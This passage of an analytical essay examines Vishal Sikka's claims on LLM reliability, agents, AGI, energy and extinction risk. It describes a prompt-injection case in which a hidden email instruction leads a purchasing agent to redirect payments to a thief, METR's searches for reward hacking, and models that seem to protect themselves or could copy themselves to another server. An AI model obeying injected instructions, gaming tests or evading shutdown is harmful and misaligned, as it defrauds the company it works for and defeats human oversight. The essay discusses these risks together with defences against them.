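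However, in the February figures, Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of only about one hour. A company paying invoices would want a success rate far above 80%, and METR doesn't estimate a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks. METR's tasks are also tidier than most office work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do substantially worse when it grades their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The estimates for long tasks are also rough, because as of January METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

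The repeated runs also show roughly how consistent agents are. METR looked at how an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, did on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Newer agents do better on tasks of that length, but the tasks with mixed results support Sikka's distrust, because a company that saw the agent succeed once on one of them couldn't count on it succeeding again.

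A checker can make up for much of this inconsistency, especially in mathematics. An LLM can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. An unchecked proof of a million lines, each with a 99.99% chance of being right, would contain about 100 errors. Lean would reject a proof with even one invalid step, and the LLM could then try again.

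Most businesses have nothing like Lean to check their work. Lean can confirm a proof because mathematicians can state exactly what they want to prove, but nobody has written exact rules for deciding whether a supplier is trustworthy.

### Accurate agents can still do harm

In his keynote, Sikka warned that "swarms of agents" can be made to act recklessly. Checking answers for accuracy would help only a little. Suppose a thief sends a company's purchasing agent an email that appears to come from a supplier and contains a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details. The agent makes the change and pays the amount due. If it also passes the new details to the agents that handle accounts and future orders, several more payments may go to the thief before anyone notices. Checking only the arithmetic would not reveal the theft, because every sum is right.

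The company would do better to limit what its agents can do. It could require a person to approve any change of bank details, cap the size of payments and keep a way to stop all the agents at once. Hila has a somewhat similar control for data, according to its home page, which lets administrators restrict who has access to what. Such limits also reduce the damage from ordinary mistakes, but they don't make an agent more accurate.

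METR looks for "reward hacks", a kind of behaviour between error and misconduct in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test without doing the task properly. It searches for them with LLMs, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs. The builder of a composite system has to consider the same risk, because an agent that can keep retrying may find a wrong answer that satisfies the checker.

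### His enthusiasm for AI coding

Sikka's praise for AI coding tools is consistent with his doubts. The friend who took 14 days to rebuild a service that had taken 15 engineers nine months was an expert, and he could check the new service against the old one by giving both the same input and looking for differences.

Willison quotes a comment on a larger example, in which AI wrote a million lines of code to translate a program from one language to another. After a couple of months of refinement, the software was running on millions of developers' machines. The commenter credited the combination of a verification system and proper direction, and thought some people undersold the achievement by dismissing it because the old program served as an "oracle", a source of known right answers. Sikka could accept that explanation and still doubt an LLM working alone.

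Hang Ten, the company he launched in June 2026, applies the same method commercially. In the blog post that Channel Dive quoted, Sikka lists an "expert FDE Bench" and a library of reusable skills alongside agentic code generation. FDE usually stands for forward-deployed engineer, someone who works closely with a customer to adapt software to its needs. One of the company's specialities is moving businesses from older SAP software to newer versions. This should be a good use for coding agents because engineers can check the results, for example by running last year's payroll through both systems and investigating every payment that differs. *AI super-users seeing productivity gains* (Padmanabhan, 2026) reports that Sikka had already told the summit audience that AI could transform "every existing system, especially legacy systems inside enterprises".

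Hang Ten's business is hard to reconcile with the paper. Theorem 1 has no exception for coding agents, and the Sikkas single out LLM-written software as a case where checking is difficult. If they were right that agents must fail at any task of cubic complexity, a company that builds finance software with agents would be taking a serious risk. Sikka's more modest view, that an LLM needs good checks and people who know its limits, fits Hang Ten's method and has much better evidence.

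He has money at stake on both sides. Vianai has more to sell if customers believe LLMs are unreliable on their own, and Hang Ten benefits if they believe agents can produce good business software cheaply. Sikka was running Vianai when he co-wrote the paper, and a Vianai employee contributed measurements. The Sikkas thank Navin Budhiraja and Sanjay Rajagopalan of Vianai for advice, and both men are now among Hang Ten's leaders, according to *Rebuilding Enterprise Software for the Agentic Era* (Chaddha, 2026). Chaddha, whose firm Mayfield led the investment in Hang Ten, says the company builds and runs software "at a fraction of the cost and time" and names Siemens Energy as a customer, but he gives no figures for costs or errors.

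## Why he calls talk of AGI nonsense

In a session called "Can India win the AI race" at the India Today AI Summit in February 2026, Sikka said that "the whole thing about AGI" is "all nonsense" and that people should abandon it (India Today, 2026). The reporter describes AGI as a state in which AI "starts thinking like humans", but Sikka doesn't seem to have defined the term himself. This makes his remark hard to test, because some people use the term for a system that matches an ordinary person at most mental work, and others for one that could rival Einstein.

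Sikka's words best fit the idea that AGI is the wrong goal, rather than that it is impossible or a long way off. India Today reports that he wanted to stop the discussion of AGI and concentrate on using AI as a tool for knowledge work and repetitive tasks. Digital Watch's transcript also shows that he ended his keynote by hoping AI would help a billion people to make lives of their own and not "some artificial general life".

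At the summit, Sikka urged India to "leapfrog" today's AI and build the next generation, and he didn't say that AGI is impossible. He may well think it is distant, but Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expressed that view much more clearly in Delhi the same week. According to Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026), LeCun also argued that AI should enhance human intelligence, not replace it. Sikka's remark is closer to that argument than to LeCun's forecast.

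### Whether a tool can be general

Sikka told the session that AI "is not a friend. It is a tool", though an "unbelievably powerful" one. According to Business Today, he also thinks it demands human rigour and judgment. That is good advice for anyone using today's LLMs, but the word "tool" describes how people use a system, not how much it can do. A law firm could have a system that matched its partners at every kind of mental work and still require a partner to approve each contract.

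To show that AGI is the wrong goal, Sikka would need evidence that pursuing it leads to worse tools. So far it seems to have led to better ones. The same general-purpose LLMs write software, translate text and summarise contracts, and companies that openly pursue AGI built many of the best. Sikka was an early donor to one of these companies, OpenAI. Its founding announcement named him as an advisor and discussed the good and harm that human-level AI might do. But he gave a more practical reason for the donation in the India Today session, saying "We had to have an AI platform that we could use," so perhaps he never shared OpenAI's larger ambition.

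### The physical world

In his keynote, Sikka called understanding the world and physical movement "one of the next frontiers" for AI. He quoted a line from the *Bhaja Govindam*, a Hindu devotional poem, to argue that book knowledge doesn't help a person facing death. He said wisdom comes "from living, from doing, from being in the world".

This is a fair criticism of a model trained only on text. Such a model may have been trained on thousands of descriptions of kitchens and still be unable to guide a robot's hand to pick up an egg without crushing it, since few people write down how hard they grip. But developers also train AI on video and robot sensor data, so the criticism doesn't apply to AI in general.

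Whether it counts against AGI depends on the definition. A paralysed physicist still has general intelligence, so an AGI might not need a body, though it would need to know what happens when somebody knocks a glass off a table. Sikka's word "frontier" also implies that AI may get there.

His forecasts about driving have had mixed results. In a 2018 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he said that self-driving cars were not close because of "structural problems that have to be solved". Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. But its cars drive only in areas it has mapped, so they don't contradict his later prediction that no car will be able to drive itself everywhere within fifty years.

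### Energy

Sikka said that a data centre under construction in California will use 720 megawatts. He compared it with a human being, who eats about 2,000 calories a day and so runs on roughly 100 watts, of which the brain and nervous system use 15 to 20. The figure for the body is right, since 2,000 kilocalories a day is 97 watts. He also said that a laptop in sleep mode uses more power than a brain, which is wrong because a sleeping laptop usually needs a watt or two at most.

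At 20 watts each, 36 million brains could run on 720 megawatts. But a data centre of that size serves many people at once, so it is more useful to compare the energy that the site and a brain each need for the same task. If the site ran at full power and answered 100 million requests an hour, each request would take 7.2 watt-hours, which a 20-watt brain uses in about 22 minutes.

An analyst's brain would use 40 watt-hours in the two hours needed to write a market summary, over five times as much as the data centre would use to answer the same request. But the analyst could recall the capital of Peru in a second, and the data centre would use more than a thousand times as much energy as the brain to answer that. The result depends on the task and on how many requests the site really handles, which Sikka didn't mention.

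Training takes energy too. A training run that drew 100 megawatts for 100 days would use 240 gigawatt-hours, the amount 68,000 human brains use in their first twenty years. But each person has to learn everything afresh, while a developer can copy a trained model. Divided among 100 million users, the training energy would come to 2.4 kilowatt-hours each.

Sikka also finds it absurd that the processors start all over again when he makes "a tiny change" to a prompt, but they don't always have to. In most LLMs, the calculations for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a provider can store the results for the unchanged opening of a prompt and resume at the first change. Editing the last line of a fifty-page prompt may require little computation beyond generating the new answer, while editing the first line means processing all fifty pages again.

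Sikka is right that AI uses a lot of energy, which could delay AGI or keep it expensive. But the brain is a poor example for anyone who thinks AGI is impossible, because it shows that general intelligence can run on 20 watts. Sikka seems to see energy use as an engineering problem. He said there were "many zeros still to be removed" from the models' energy use, and told NDTV that AI needs "massive energy access", while praising India's plan to expand nuclear power tenfold by 2047.

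### Why the 2025 paper doesn't rule out AGI

Theorem 1, even if it were sound, would limit only LLMs and agents built on them, and an AGI need not be either. The paper also sets the wrong standard for AGI, which is usually defined as matching human abilities. No human can list a trillion strings or compare 6×10¹⁶ routes. A proof that AGI is impossible would have to identify a mental task that people can do and machines can't. Most of the Sikkas' examples are tasks that become too large for people well before they become too large for computers.

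### His training in classical AI

Sikka learned AI when much of the field still relied on explicit symbols, logic and rules. He told Knowledge at Wharton that he met Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, when he was about 20. At Stanford, John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, headed the committee for his qualifying exam. The Stanford Logic Group lists Sikka's 1996 doctoral thesis as "Integrating Specialized Procedures into Proof Systems". Michael Genesereth, the professor in the group, was presumably his adviser, though the group's list of theses doesn't name advisers.

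Sikka summarised the project in *Integrating Specialized Procedures in Proof Systems* (1994), while he was still a student. He wanted a general program for logical reasoning to be able to call on specialised ones. For example, to apply a rule that pilots must rest after flying for more than eight hours, the general program needs a pilot's flight time. It could derive this from the axioms of arithmetic in many tiny steps, but a subtraction routine would be faster. Sikka's system, C-FOL, let people describe such a routine to the general program instead of building it in. He also gave results on soundness (every conclusion the system reaches follows from its premises) and completeness (the system can reach every conclusion that follows).

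Hila divides the work in a similar way when an LLM writes a query and a database does the sums, but its general part is an LLM rather than logic. The thesis may have shaped the product, though this is an inference. Sikka did connect the thesis with more general AI in 2018, saying that the field needed "broader, more resilient, more general-purpose approaches" and that his thesis was "along these lines".

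He also said that AI was "nowhere close" to Minsky's "society of mind", the idea that intelligence arises from many simple processes that are not intelligent by themselves. He regretted that nobody had yet combined symbolic methods with neural networks, as Minsky had hoped in 1991. So Sikka has spent much of his life wanting AI to become more general. Perhaps he wants people to abandon the industry's talk about AGI but not the research.

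The AI booms he has seen may add to his impatience, though this too is an inference. By his own count he has worked in AI for 38 years, so he started around 1988, as a boom in rule-based "expert systems" was collapsing. In 2018 he predicted that the excitement over neural networks would also produce great applications and then die, and that broader kinds of AI would come in a later wave. The applications came, but the boom has since grown enormously and has produced reasoning models.

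In 2018 Sikka said that no AI service could answer the question "How tall was the President of the United States when Barack Obama was born?" because that meant combining the date, the president and his height. Today's chatbots handle questions like this easily. In 2026 he used a question about Obama's father, but now he complained that an LLM doesn't understand the question even if it answers correctly. That may be true, but it is much harder to test than his 2018 claim that machines would get the answer wrong.

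Another of his predictions from that interview has held up better. He expected that within his lifetime, or certainly his children's, machines would do any work "that can be precisely formulated" far better than people, who would still have to find the problems worth solving. Mathematical problems are among the most precisely formulated, and AI has recently made some of its most striking advances in mathematics, including the faster shortest-path method. If Sikka still believes his prediction, he expects something close to AGI for a large share of human work.

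### Forecasts of AGI

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke just before Sikka at the February summit and has a very different view of AGI. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reports that he expects it within two to three years and is "updating nearer and nearer". He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. To test for it, he suggests training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

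DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg thinks the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 is over 50%, and his provisional estimate is 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg has used that term for a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. Discovering general relativity is much harder, so his forecast could come true years before a system passes Hassabis's test.

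Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further at the summit. The Core's *Superintelligence To Diffusion Gap* (2026) reports that he said early forms of superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human, might appear within a few years.

All three work for companies that profit from high expectations, but they also see new models before outsiders do. If Sikka meant that AGI is far away, Legg's forecast contradicts him, and it will be clear by the end of 2027 whether Legg was right. If he meant that AGI is the wrong goal, no forecast can refute him, because AGI could be close and still be unwise to pursue.

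Sikka could more easily share the position of Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly and that the pace of adaptation will determine how quickly AI has effects. For instance, a hospital might have an excellent diagnostic system and still spend years settling who is liable for its mistakes.

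Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity, as a technology whose effects unfold over decades, in the podcast *Beyond Superintelligence* with Nidhi Singh (Singh and Kapoor, 2025). Sikka similarly described AI's impact as "real, but not sudden" in Business Today's *One Person, 14 Days, 15 Engineers Replaced* (2026), although he also spoke of "creative destruction at hyper speed".

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. This fits Sikka's prediction about precisely formulated work. But they call AI transformative and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, so they give little support to his claim that talk of AGI is nonsense.

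### Extinction and safety

In September 2026, when warnings that AI could cause human extinction were unusually prominent, Sikka rejected them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's head of alignment science agreed that AI could kill humanity. In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS News, "We need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). On 20 September, Business Today quoted Sikka in the headline "AI ending humanity is nonsense". He said he did not know why people in "elite frontier labs" were making such statements.

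That remark casts doubt on the motives of the people giving the warnings, not on what they say. Axios notes that critics see hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing" when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. But a researcher who resigns has little reason to market a former employer. Stuart Russell, who has warned for years that AI could escape human control, is a university professor. Sikka calls him a friend, and both did their doctorates in the Stanford Logic Group.

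Sikka himself said in the 2018 interview that "humanity will probably end" if people did not learn to innovate. He cited the aerospace engineer Paul MacCready's view that a "silicon life form" would probably succeed an uncreative human race. He may not have meant this literally, as he went on to say how excited he was about the future.

His September remark need not contradict the keynote in which he called AI safety an "existential issue" and held up nuclear power as a model. He could believe both that AI needs strict control and that, with it, AI won't wipe anyone out. Nuclear power's controls include licences, inspections, backup cooling and automatic shutdown, yet disasters still happened at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Engineers also understand fairly well how a reactor fails, and nobody can copy one over the internet.

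Sikka doesn't think AI has to understand anything to be dangerous. He told NDTV that models that seem to protect themselves in tests are "merely imitating patterns observed in training data", but he also warned there of catastrophe if agents control computer systems. An agent that copied itself to another server because it had learned the pattern from science fiction would be just as hard to shut down as one that wanted to survive. He says nobody yet knows how to deal with reckless swarms of agents. If that is right, he has little basis for being sure that the worst outcome is nonsense.
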